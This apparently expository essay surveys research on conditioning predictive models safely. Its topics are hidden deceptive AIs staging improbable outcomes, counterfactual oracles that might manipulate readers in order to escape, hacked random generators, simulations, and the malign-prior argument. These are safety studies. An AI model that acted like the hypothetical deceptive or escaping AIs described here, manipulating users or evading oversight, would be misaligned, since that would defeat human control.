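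A better predictor would give this possibility less weight, because it would have read most of what the field has published and could be more certain that no such programme exists, just as a predictor that knew Evan Hubinger's background could rule out homesickness. Developers could restore some of the uncertainty by removing text that contradicts the supposed progress from the training data. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this but note that the model would have to remain unaware of the filter, because otherwise it could attribute the missing documents to filtering.

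### When an AI is the obvious author

So far the AI has been a secret one with its own plans. A predictor can also attribute a document to an AI simply because AIs write many documents of that kind, and the chess example shows how quickly that attribution can change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1990 computers played one recorded game in a hundred and produced an exceptionally strong one once in 100,000 games, while people did so once in 10,000. An exceptional game was then about a thousand times more likely to come from people. If by 2022 half of all recorded games were between computers, and half of those games were exceptional, the odds would be 5,000 to one in favour of computers, even though people played as well as before.

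Hubinger and colleagues saw an early sign of the same thing in text. They gave text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3.5 that had judged the newspaper articles, the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland essay about job losses and misuse. When they then had it complete the sentence "This article was written by", it answered "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly after the title, it named a human-sounding author, Sophia. The model may have seen enough of its own prose in the essay to recognise the style, or it may have answered this way because only articles by AI systems tend to end with such a line. Further training might also have taught it to call itself an AI. When they repeated the test later with the same settings, the output was different. The transcript is now mainly of historical interest, as an illustration of why they worried.

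By 2026, AI systems were producing results in mathematics that a few years earlier would have suggested a brilliant human or a hoax. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented ten more results on long-standing open problems. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google had also announced advances.

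The largest release came on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented results from an internal model and said that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems given to the model. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven. OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, and mathematicians had not yet confirmed them. The company had translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, but acknowledged that the others might contain errors.

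If a correct proof of an old problem appears within hours, a predictor can be confident that an AI wrote it, even if AIs rarely solve such problems. Suppose an AI succeeds one time in a thousand and a human expert with three hours succeeds one time in a billion. The odds in favour of the AI are then a million to one, before allowing for how many such attempts AIs make. Only a predictor that has read about these systems can make this inference. One whose training data ended in 2020 would have to choose between other explanations, such as a human genius, a hoax or something stranger.

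A solution that appears suddenly can also be one that already existed. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls an embarrassment from October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had only found existing solutions. If a correct proof appears overnight, rediscovery would be a likely explanation for an obscure problem, but not for one that hundreds of specialists have been watching.

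A hidden AI is a less likely explanation when a known AI system could also have found the solution. In the earlier example of the solution that had passed the checks, without the secret research programme, suppose there is now a one in 10,000 chance that a company's AI system finds a real solution this year and the company publishes it openly. The known system then gets about 90 percent of the probability, the hidden AI about 9 percent and people about 1 percent. The hidden AI's share was 91 percent before, and it fell because the known system was added, not because the hidden AI's own weight changed. The user who wanted human research is even less likely to get it.

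Whether that is harmless depends on the known system. If one such system in ten would plant something dangerous in its solution, the total probability of a dangerous author is about 18 percent, and half of that comes from known systems. Lucassen and Hubinger's post leaves open whether friendly AIs might also try to reach users through their predictions. If so, some of the staged solutions would be good.

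Mathematics is the most favourable case because a proof can be checked without trusting its author. Jermyn tried to extend this to alignment research in a post whose prompts describe a researcher called Alice, who has solved 47 open problems with proofs that both machines and well-regarded people have verified. Since an AI that had taken over could have corrupted the verifiers in the story, Jermyn proposed asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them in the real world. Correct proofs would show that the predictor is imitating somebody able rather than merely confident, but, as Jermyn recognised, they would not show what Alice wants, since a deceptive Alice could prove theorems as well as an honest one.

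A user could instead accept only proofs that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. People know how to formally verify very little of what they want from a powerful AI, and the checking software may have flaws. The proof might also affect the people who read it.

They see some promise in conditionals that make any AI author likely to be trustworthy, such as news that every major laboratory has adopted a particular method of building safe systems. The effect of such news depends on the predictor's prior probability that the method works. Suppose that announcements of success would appear 80 percent of the time if the method worked and 20 percent of the time if it did not. A predictor that gave the method a 50 percent chance of working would raise that to 80 percent. A predictor that gave it one chance in 10,000 would raise that only to about one in 2,500,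 and would conclude that the laboratories were mistaken or that somebody was manipulating them.

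## A long research history assembled from unlikely steps

A user who cannot be sure that an AI author would be trustworthy can instead describe a world without AI. The most elaborate attempt is a prompt in Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models*, in which humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000. Governments treat chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, computers run only software that an inspector has signed, and the world spends 2 percent of its economic output on alignment. The ban lasts 2,000 years, and although people occasionally break it, nobody builds a system with human-level ability in any field. In the year 4000, researchers announce a solution to alignment and publish a textbook with proofs. Over the next century, engineers build proof-checking machines that verify the book, and independent researchers agree that it is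 correct. The prompt ends where the textbook begins, so the predictor has to write the textbook.

Jermyn acknowledged that this is an improbable world. He wrote that a solution to alignment may not be improbable in itself, but that nobody knows how to specify probable worlds in any detail.

### Who kept the ban

The commenter who suspected an AI of making the world behave strangely was discussing a milder case, a world that had outlawed simulations, and the suspicion is stronger here. As an invented example, a predictor might give a worldwide ban in 2000 a chance of one in 10,000, the ban's survival for 2,000 years one in 1,000, and a finished and verified textbook at the end one in ten. The chance that people produce the whole history is then one in 100 million, or about 27 bits of improbability. If a hidden AI has a prior of one in 1,000 and would certainly stage this history, it is the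 more likely explanation by 100,000 to one.

One reply is that a powerful religion hostile to computers could explain such a world. This has some force because one cause can account for several strange facts at once. If such a religion had a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising and a 1 in 100 chance of leading to the whole history, people would produce that history one time in a million, a hundred times more often than before. The AI explanation would still be favored by a thousand to one. The two explanations would be equally likely only if just one hidden AI in a thousand chose to stage this particular history.

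The commenter therefore recommended running only worlds that are reasonably probable given the present one. That meant having predicted people answer questions by consulting predicted copies of themselves, instead of describing a distant civilisation. Another participant worried that a world with enough computing power to do this would also contain somebody careless enough to build a dangerous AI.

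The prompt also contradicts a current predictor's training data, since text up to 2022 shows that nobody banned machine learning in 2000. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for a model with data up to 2022 that receives news of a nuclear war in 2020. The model might accept the altered past, but it might also treat the news as fiction or infer that an AI had manipulated events. For a model whose training text ended in 1999, the ban would be unlikely but would not contradict the data. If that model gave a hidden AI a probability of one in a billion, people would be a ten times likelier explanation of the one-in-100-million history. However, nobody would have built such a model in a world that enforced the ban. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor that treats its own existence as a fixed fact would predict that somebody finds a way to create it in every history.

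Jermyn proposed sampling several textbooks from histories with different dates, resources and restrictions, in case the prompt underestimated the time or money that researchers need. The user would compare the textbooks and check their proofs on trusted machines. This should catch cases where the predicted researchers were confused, but it works less well against a hidden AI. If the odds in every history are 100,000 to one that an AI wrote the textbook, nearly all the textbooks have an AI author and their agreement proves little.

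A different commenter doubted that any model could follow the world through 2,000 years and asked why, if the story only sets the scene, it would be safer than asking for the textbook directly. The reply was that the model only predicts the next observation, so a direct question might not get a true answer.

### What a condition costs and what it removes

Jermyn later stopped using altered pasts and considered only conditions on events after the model's training data end. His first examples are hardly improbable. The user asks for the Alignment Forum as it will look in five years, perhaps with the condition that researchers spend more time on the questions that seem most important, or for a post in which those researchers explain what they wish they had worked on instead. Requests set much further in the future require some reason for AI progress to slow down. His mild example was a US ban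 on exporting chip designs, which would hold back production for a few years while companies build factories in the US.

Besides the nuclear war that researchers survive, Hubinger and colleagues list a catastrophic solar flare and a natural disaster that destroys chip factories. The user could read the war survivors' research even though the survivors could do little with it.

Every such condition lowers the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI during the predicted years, but makes it more likely that an AI that already exists staged the event. The table adds up both risks for a request for ten years of research, using invented numbers: a one in a thousand chance that a hidden AI capable of staging anything exists today, and a 30 percent chance, without any condition, that a new dangerous AI appears within the ten years.

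| Condition | Chance of the event | Chance of a new AI, given the event | People write the research | A new AI writes it | An AI that already existed writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | certain | 30% | 70% | 30% | 0.1% |
| US bans exports of chip designs | 1 in 20 | 20% | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Disaster destroys chip factories | 1 in 100 | 10% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Nuclear war that researchers survive | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 49% | 0.5% | 50% |

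The war removes almost all of the risk from new AIs but still gives the worst result, because it is no more probable than the hidden AI. Training only on older text would lower the hidden AI's prior and so shrink the last column in every row. To limit the loss of data, Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting enough text now to train future models, while AIs write less of it than they will later.

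The dates of the events matter too. Jermyn's more ambitious idea was a religion that sees dignity only in human work and steers civilisation away from AI. He wanted the chip restrictions to take effect first, so that a new AI would be an unlikely explanation for the religion. An ideal predictor would reach the same conclusion if it read about the religion first, as long as the dates stayed the same. But the restrictions would not make an AI that existed before them a less likely explanation.

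Hindsight can identify useful conditions that are not very improbable. Lucassen and Hubinger imagine a laboratory that pursued one line of research, failed, and now knows that another line would have succeeded. It could take a model trained on text from before the choice and condition on having chosen the other line. If the laboratory was about equally likely to choose either line, this condition adds about one bit of improbability.

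When people do something unusual in the real world on a predictor's advice, later predictors with data about it assign a slightly higher probability to a manipulative AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer a few actions with broad effects to many with narrow ones.

### One run or two

A user can condition on all the steps of a plan in one run of the predictor or give each step its own run. Lucassen and Hubinger worked out the chances for two steps. Suppose the predictor's prior for an honest world, one without a hidden AI, is 99 percent, and each step independently has a 10 percent chance of succeeding.

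In 100 out of 10,000 worlds, a hidden AI makes both steps appear to succeed. In the other 9,900, each step succeeds 990 times, and both succeed together 99 times. A run conditioned on both steps succeeding is therefore about as likely to come from a world with a hidden AI as from an honest one without it. A run conditioned on only one step succeeding could come from the same 100 worlds with a hidden AI or from 990 honest ones, so it is honest 91 percent of the time. Two such runs are both honest about 82 percent of the time.

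In the table, n is the prior for an honest world, and x₁ and x₂ are the chances of the two steps.

| Method | Formula | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out both steps | x₁x₂ | 1% |
| Carry out step 1 and read step 2 from a run | x₁ × nx₂ / (nx₂ + 1 - n) | 9% |
| One joint run | nx₁x₂ / (nx₁x₂ + 1 - n) | 50% |
| Two separate runs | nx₁ / (nx₁ + 1 - n) × nx₂ / (nx₂ + 1 - n) | 82% |

If, as before, honest runs always succeed and staged ones always end in disaster, a joint run is always better than carrying out one step and reading the other. Lucassen and Hubinger found this odd because it means asking for a whole solution is better than asking for half and finding the rest oneself.

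The joint run beats separate runs when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2 - 1/n, which is 0.99 here. Lucassen and Hubinger's example has a 90 percent step and a 10 percent step, and with this prior the two methods do nearly the same, with 89.9 percent for the joint run and 89.8 percent for separate runs. With two 80 percent steps, the joint run gives 98.4 percent and separate runs give 97.5 percent. The joint run does better because even a run with no condition has a 1 percent chance of coming from a world with a hidden AI, and separate runs take that chance twice. By the earlier rule for a single run, carrying out the plan beats the joint run only if x₁x₂ is greater than 2 - 1/n, so here the plan would have to be almost certain to work.

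Longer plans favor separate runs more strongly. If each of four steps has a 10 percent chance per attempt, one joint run succeeds about 1 percent of the time, while four separate runs succeed 68 percent of the time. But steps often depend on each other. If the second of two steps succeeds 90 percent of the time when the first does, both succeed on 9 percent of attempts, and the joint run succeeds 90 percent of the time.

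A plan can also fail by taking too long. Lucassen and Hubinger imagine a group that expects to solve alignment in 35 years and expects advanced AI in 25, with a standard deviation of 5 years for each. If the two dates are independent, the group finishes first about 8 percent of the time. Predicted research that saved ten years would raise this to 50 percent, saving twenty years would raise it to 92 percent, and saving thirty would raise it to 99.8 percent. The group could therefore accept up to an 84 percent chance of a staged run to save the first ten years, but only about 8 percent to save the last ten.

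### Repeating and chaining runs

The 82 percent figure treats the two runs as independent. Hubinger and colleagues note that if each run has a probability p of predicting a deceptive AI, a user can expect to meet one after roughly 1/p runs. If p is 1 percent, that is 100 runs, and the chance of meeting at least one deceptive AI by then is 63 percent. Anyone who splits a problem into hundreds of pieces therefore needs each piece to be quite probable.

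The risk grows more slowly if the runs are correlated. Suppose the predictor is certain whether a hidden AI exists and only the user is unsure. Either all the runs are staged or none are, so a user who puts the chance at 1 percent faces the same 1 percent risk after one run or a thousand. In the two-step example, complete correlation would raise 82 percent to 91 percent. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that a hidden AI could weaken the correlation by keeping signs of itself off the internet. The predictor would then stay uncertain, and more of the risk would vary from run to run.

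A user could also ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If one run in ten is staged, independently of the others, most of five runs will be staged less than 1 percent of the time. Majority voting only helps if the outvoted staged answers do no harm, but Hubinger and colleagues raise the possibility that a predicted AI would try to hack the computers that run it.

Some research has to happen in sequence. Asking for it a year at a time, with each run conditioned on the earlier research existing today, makes the hidden AI an increasingly likely source, because a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Suppose people have a one in ten chance of producing a particular year's worth of research in a year, but only a one in 10,000 chance of producing it overnight. If the prior probability of the hidden AI is one in a thousand, the AI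 is behind the research in the first run about 1 percent of the time and in the second about 91 percent. In the third run, two years of research must have appeared overnight. If people would manage that one time in 100 million, the odds in favor of the AI are 100,000 to one.

The improbability stops growing once the predictor concludes that the papers came from a predictor like itself. That conclusion would be correct, but Hubinger and colleagues see no guarantee that the predictor it imagines would be safe. They think the problem rules out most schemes in which runs of a model pass partial answers to one another. A user can still read one answer and use it to decide what to ask next, as long as the next prompt does not present that answer as something that already exists.

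### How many bits a prompt can buy

An argument from the Alignment Forum uses the improbability floor to show a limit on the whole method. If a predictor gives people a one in 32 chance of getting through the arrival of advanced AI safely, a prompt that describes success requires five bits of improvement. If the chance is one in a million, it requires 20. Suppose the predictor gives the hidden AI a probability of one in a thousand. It then attributes the success to people with 97 percent probability in the first case, but only 0.1 percent in the second. Predicting human research therefore helps mainly people who were already fairly close to succeeding.

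The limit would remain even if someone could edit the predictor's internal state so that it assumed no AI takes over. If that outcome had a one-in-a-million chance, most worlds that fit it would be strange. For example, if a war or an asteroid ends all research one time in a million, and researchers calmly finish their work one time in 100 million, then about 99 percent of the worlds without a takeover contain no useful research.

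One reply distinguished how improbable a prompt is from how demanding it is. A particular sequence of rainy and sunny days can be very improbable yet ordinary. A user could choose a sequence that keeps certain voters at home, so that politicians who favor strict AI rules win. The reply conceded that the predictor might then infer that someone had arranged the weather.

Another reply proposed predicting a researcher who wakes up on the same day repeatedly, with notes on earlier work but no memory of it. The date stays early, so fewer new AIs have time to appear, but the predictor must still explain the growing pile of notes, as it had to explain the chained papers. Someone else objected that a powerful predictor would influence the future it predicts, so its forecasts could be self-fulfilling.

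Hubinger and colleagues advise asking for no more than the model can do. A weak model cannot write a full solution to alignment, but asking for one still raises the probability it gives to an AI author, so the user takes on risk without getting a better answer. They suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring the model's performance at each, and stopping when it no longer improves. For stronger models, they set the limit at what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in perhaps five years. Asking for anything humans could not do almost guarantees that the model will predict an AI author.

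The most probable conditions on the list may be useful on their own. One example is a model that imitates a single researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. If the researcher has such a day one time in 20, the condition has an improbability of 4.3 bits, and separate runs could supply a long series of good days. Three such days in a single run would add up to 13 bits if they were independent, making them less likely than a hidden AI with a prior probability of one in a thousand. However, good days probably come in clusters, and few hidden AIs would have a reason to fake one researcher's good sleep.

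### Measuring the improbability

These calculations require the probability the predictor assigns to the condition, which the user does not have. For an exact string of text, the user can get it by multiplying the probabilities a language model gives to each successive word. But most of a string's improbability comes from its wording, so the user needs the total probability of all the texts that would report the event, and such texts may be too rare to turn up in random samples.

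ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies a small version of this problem. The researchers fed random text to models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often the model would choose one particular token, a word or fragment of a word, as its next output. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually never have produced the token.

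The more accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. For example, if an event has a probability of one in a million and the new distribution produces it half the time, each occurrence counts as 1/500,000 on average, so 500 occurrences in 1,000 samples give the right answer. The other methods, called activation extrapolation, fit a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs and estimate the rare event's probability from the tail, much as an engineer estimates a thousand-year flood from fifty years of river levels. These methods were less accurate, and the simplest of them barely improved on a constant guess, but they still work when nobody can find an example of the event.

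A user could apply importance sampling to a ban on machine learning by writing a prompt that makes reports of a ban common, collecting the model's texts, and weighting each by how much less probable it is without the prompt. The user would also need a way to recognise the reports. ARC suggests that one model could judge another's output, for instance by deciding whether a piece of code contains bugs. However, the experiments covered only single tokens, and only random inputs whose tokens were independent of each other. The researchers left real conditions, which involve long passages of connected text, to future work.

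Even a perfect estimate of a record's total probability would not show how improbable the record is under a human explanation. Suppose people would produce the record one time in a million, and a hidden AI with a prior of one in a thousand would certainly stage it. The total probability is then about one in a thousand, or ten bits of improbability, while the human explanation alone gives 20 bits. A user who measured only the total would not learn that the record is almost certainly staged.

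Hubinger and colleagues propose testing how a model's predictions change as its conditions become less likely, from a fall in the production of AI chips, through news that all AIs have spontaneously melted, to a prompt set in ancient Greece. If a user also measured the probability of each condition, and it stopped falling as the conditions became more extreme, some explanation other than the ordinary one would have become the most likely. The level at which the probability stopped falling would be roughly that explanation's improbability floor. The explanation would probably be fiction rather than a hidden AI, because people have written a great many stories about impossible worlds.

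## A random number that lands on a one-in-a-million value

The builder of a random number generator chooses its odds, so a user who conditions on its output doesn't have to guess how improbable that output is, as they would with a war or a ban on machine learning. If the generator draws a whole number from 1 to 2^20, each value has a probability of one in 1,048,576, which is exactly 20 bits of improbability. Hubinger and colleagues considered using such a draw in cases where a predictor's answer would change what it predicts.

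One example is a model that forecasts share prices. If people read that the market will fall, they sell, and the market falls. The user would rather know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. But it would be strange for everyone to ignore a powerful predictor, so a model prompted with that scenario might infer that a deceptive AI had already taken over.

### An answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a way around this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They use "oracle" to mean an AI system that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could give at least one answer that would lead its users to release it.

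Their counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give that answer. After each question there is a small chance of what they call an erasure. If no erasure happens, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. If an erasure happens, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for events to unfold and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for manipulating readers, because it can be rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

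If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a score whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, -(F - o)², is one such rule. Only erasures count towards the reward, so the best answer is the value of F to expect given an erasure.

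Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i earned 26 - i. If the forecast was public, the company earned 70 percent of that plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on public ones. A public forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come true, but the network's training did not reward finding self-fulfilling forecasts.

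The method has two restrictions. Somebody must measure the result after an erasure, so a question about a medical treatment is useful only if doctors then test the treatment. And nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

An oracle that learns this way needs some of its answers to actually be erased. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes a version that flips a coin for each question, which erases half of the answers. If the chance of erasure were 2^-20, users would have to ask about a million questions for each one the oracle could learn from.

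Hubinger and colleagues' version avoids this drawback because their predictor has already learned to predict. People commit to ignoring its output if a random number generator gives a particular value, and the user conditions on that value coming up. The commitment is ordinary because people lose only about one answer in a million by making it, so the number is the only improbable part of the conditional.

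### A hacked generator

If the number comes from a truly random process, such as a quantum measurement, a deceptive AI could not have arranged it. But the user can condition only on a record that describes the generator as random. Hubinger and colleagues note that the predictor might infer that an AI had hacked the generator or tricked people into trusting a fake one. They conclude that the one-in-a-million value would still raise the probability the predictor assigns to a deceptive AI.

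The size of the increase depends on how often a rigged source would give this value. The table gives the probability of a rigged source after the value comes up, assuming the predictor's prior was one in 100,000.

| Chance of the value in an honest draw | Rigged source always gives it | Rigged source gives it 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.002% | 0.00002% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
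| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2^20 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 2^30 | 99.99% | 99% |

In the fourth row, an honest draw contributes about 0.95 in a million to the probability of the value, and a source that always gives the value contributes ten in a million. The improbability floor is one in 100,000 if the rigged source always gives the value and one in 10 million if it does so one time in a hundred. A generator that had broken and stuck on an arbitrary number would be no more likely than an honest one to give this value, so the draw isn't evidence of a breakdown. The rival explanation has to involve somebody who knows which value matters and wants it to come up.

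Users set the odds and could make them higher than 2^-20. If they ignored the predictor one time in a hundred, they would lose 1 percent of its answers, but when the value came up, even the explanation that the source always gives that value would have a probability of only 0.1 percent.

Other predictors make this harder. If ten laboratories each ignored their own predictor one time in a hundred, using separate random number generators, all ten would ignore them at once only one time in 10^20, far below the floor. Sharing one draw would keep the chance at one in a hundred, but ten rivals are unlikely to agree to that. Hubinger and colleagues worry that even an unread prediction matters if another model predicts it and people read that model's output. They are therefore pessimistic about the whole approach and put slightly more hope in conditioning on a world with no powerful AI systems, though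 bans and disasters are again possible explanations for such a world.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose designers build the erasures into its planning world, the model it uses to choose answers. The erasures happen only there, so they don't depend on a random number landing on a rare value, and there is nothing improbable to explain. This is an intervention, like giving a thousand researchers ten years of funding in the earlier example. A user who can only write prompts can't change a predictor's model of the world in this way.

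### Physical and arbitrary cameras

Hubinger and colleagues raise a stranger possibility than a hacked generator, that the predictor's data come from a computer simulation. Whoever runs the simulation could make any generator give any number. The predictor might then expect them to intervene again, and its predictions could change abruptly for no reason within the simulated world. A malign AI in the future could even run many simulations of the predictor's surroundings to influence its predictions.

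A faithful simulation gives the value one time in 2^20, like reality, so only simulations that interfere gain weight from the draw. Suppose the predictor gives a simulation a prior of one in 10,000 and thinks that one simulation in a thousand would arrange this number. The joint probability is then one in 10 million, the same as for the rigged source that gives the value one time in a hundred. When both explanations are included, the honest draw has a probability of about 83 percent and each of the other two has about 9 percent.

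Training only on old text could lower the prior for a hidden AI, but not for a simulation, since a simulation can be set in any year. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat the simulation prior as another lower limit on how improbable a prompt can safely be, and one that users cannot change.

Whether the limit exists depends on how the predictor models its camera. It may model its data as coming from one physical process, such as developers copying certain websites between 2015 and 2022. It can be uncertain about the details but give weight only to processes of that kind. Data from simulated websites would come through a different camera, so they wouldn't affect its predictions, even if its model of the world includes simulations.

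Alternatively, the predictor may consider any process that could have generated the data and weigh each one by how well it fits. A simulation of those websites fits the data as well as the real websites do, so it remains a candidate. When something happens that would be convenient in a simulation, the predictor gives the simulation more weight. A predictor with a physical camera avoids this, but the hacked generator is still a possible explanation.

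The training data cannot easily separate the two kinds of predictor, because both predict it well. Hubinger and colleagues think an arbitrary camera is probably the simplest to learn, since a general search over possible sources needs no built-in facts about which sources are real. They had hoped that a model would not represent simulations, because doing so never helps it in training, but a general search would include them anyway. A model might also consider the simulation and disregard it on principle, as some people refuse to give in to blackmail, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could get a system that only predicts to do this.

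A prompt cannot settle the matter either, because anything in a prompt could also occur in a simulation. They suggest instead that developers could collect training data in as simple a way as possible, so that the physical camera is easier to learn, and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check which kind of camera the model has learned. They add that one of the simplest ways for a model to avoid a general search is to be deceptive, since a deceptive model does not need to store a description of its camera because it can work out in each case which prediction would gain it the most power.

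### Agents inside the hypotheses

The Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, is the extreme case of an arbitrary camera. It covers every program that runs without input on a simple idealised computer and prints a string of symbols. A program n bits long has a weight of about 2^-n, and the probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict whether 0 or 1 follows 0101, one compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, but theorists use it as a model of ideal prediction.

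In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that agents inside these programs could steer the predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument at length.

The argument starts from the fact that a very short program can describe a whole universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. He estimates that it would take about 16 bytes (128 bits), with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, to specify the rules, a starting pattern that could give rise to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading off some part of the grid.

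Intelligent beings in such a universe might discover that its laws are simple and conclude that its output influences anyone, in any other universe, who predicts with the Solomonoff prior. They could simulate other civilisations to learn what data those predictors see, then reproduce it where their own program reads its output. As long as the output matched, the program would keep its weight. At an important moment they would send something false, for instance to get people to build an AI that served the beings' aims.

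Such a roundabout program could rival one that simply simulates our universe and reads off a camera. The laws of our universe may be short, but instructions for finding one camera among all its matter, and for turning the camera's state into bits, could be very long. Beings who want to influence decisions would look for cameras anyway, so the roundabout program may not need those instructions. Xu compares this to a programming language in which the programmer has to type every character ten times. The shortest way to write most programs in that language is to type one command that runs code in an ordinary language.

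Both programs have to pick out our universe and this camera. If the beings chose among universes and cameras in the same proportions as the predictor does, their program would need everything the direct one needs, plus 128 bits for their own universe. They therefore have to save at least 128 bits by concentrating on places they care about. Xu suggests that they would ignore all but one universe in a million to a billion, because only some versions of the prior give their own universe much weight, and all but one decision in a thousand. This saves 30 to 40 bits. The rest has to come from the difficulty of describing a camera in basic physics. Xu thinks there is plenty of room for this, since he guesses that picking out an important decision made with the prior takes at least a megabyte of information.

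In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retold the argument as a story about our descendants. They find that physics amounts to a tiny program for a kind of computer that one civilisation in a million uses, and they suspect that they exist inside somebody's prediction. They decide to act on this with 1 percent probability, which lowers their program's weight by only about 7 bits. They then build signals that some output rule might pick up, such as patterns in star-sized clumps of matter, unprecedented high-energy experiments and a quadrillion cameras, but they never learn whether any of it worked.

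### Replies to the argument

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that the beings are unnecessary. If the beings choose at random among important worlds they could exploit, and happen to choose ours, then a program without beings could choose from the same worlds directly. It would make the same predictions up to the moment of betrayal, and it would be shorter because it leaves out the beings, their universe and their reasons for sending anything. The long instructions for finding the camera give the beings no advantage, because the beings have to find it too. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with beings were simpler, people would have to believe it about their own lives too.

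Defenders of the argument doubt that the direct program is shorter. It has to define "important and exploitable" in code, whereas a simple universe might produce beings who work out for themselves what is worth exploiting. Nobody has written out either description to compare their lengths in bits.

Cohen had also argued with Christiano about whether the beings could know where their universe's output comes from. In his example, the program's output depends on 80 instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are 3^80 possibilities, about 127 bits, and the beings cannot learn which is right from anything they observe, however intelligent they are. Cohen thought that sensible beings would not spend resources on a blind guess. Christiano answered that they need not guess right, because most output rules produce garbage and can be ignored, and the beings can aim at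 many of the others at once. The data they produce only has to be easier to read off than the data from a random camera on Earth, which was not built with any output rule in mind.

The predictor's learning also limits how often the beings can mislead it. Given enough data, the Solomonoff predictor does as well as the best program in any world that a program could generate. Each time the beings send something false, the next observation contradicts them and their program loses its weight. One false prediction at a critical moment might still be enough for them. The guarantee of matching the best program does not cover worlds whose events depend on the predictor's answers. Leaving the answers unread, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's scheme, would remove that dependence.

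Xu also considers the objection that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. He replies that nobody has to write the betrayal into the program, because it follows from what the beings want. Another objection is that beings with opposite aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that a single simple universe might have most of the influence over a given decision, or that a hundred universes could each act with 1 percent probability, which would give each of them a hundredth of the gains on average.

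The malign prior argument remains contested. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on it from 2018 to April 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, suspected a simple flaw that other critics had missed. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take it more seriously, though with many reservations, because the Solomonoff prior does not assign high probability to being run on a computer inside the world it predicts. An unconvinced commenter on Wyeth's post noted that any real machine could only approximate the prior, so the argument might not apply to such a machine.

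Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the Solomonoff prior is not essential. A predictor is open to the same kind of influence if it prefers simple explanations, considers any possible source for its data, and can reason well enough about who might be simulating it. Most powerful predictors would probably prefer simple explanations and reason well enough, so whether they consider any possible source matters more than whether they use the Solomonoff prior.

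For systems trained on human behaviour, Cohen and Hutter offer a more direct reason for confidence. An imitation learner is trained to do what a person would do. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let humanity die out. A learner that did both would be an extremely poor imitation, and training pushes towards good ones. Cohen and Hutter therefore demand careful support for every step of any account of how something inside the learner would hijack it. They note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the advanced systems people will actually build.

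This is good evidence about a model that continues ordinary human text. It is weaker evidence about a predictor given a very improbable prompt, because that predictor may imitate a hidden AI even if nothing has hijacked it.

### Predicted people who notice their luck

The people in the predicted world also see the number come up. They made the commitment, so they know that somebody may be asking a predictor for exactly this outcome. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an event that is very unlikely in reality but certain in a simulation is strong evidence to them that they are simulated.

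The scheme's design makes this evidence about as strong as it could be. Suppose users ask the predictor 1,048,576 questions, each time conditioning on the lucky value. In reality the value comes up about once, but it comes up in every predicted world, so about a million predicted groups of people see it for each real group that does. A researcher who sees the value, and who thinks that predicted people have experiences like her own, should conclude that the odds are about a million to one that she is being predicted. A more sceptical researcher who had put the chance of living inside such a prediction at one in a million would now put it at about 51 percent. If the value had a one-in-a-hundred chance of coming up, there would still be about a hundred predicted groups for each real one.

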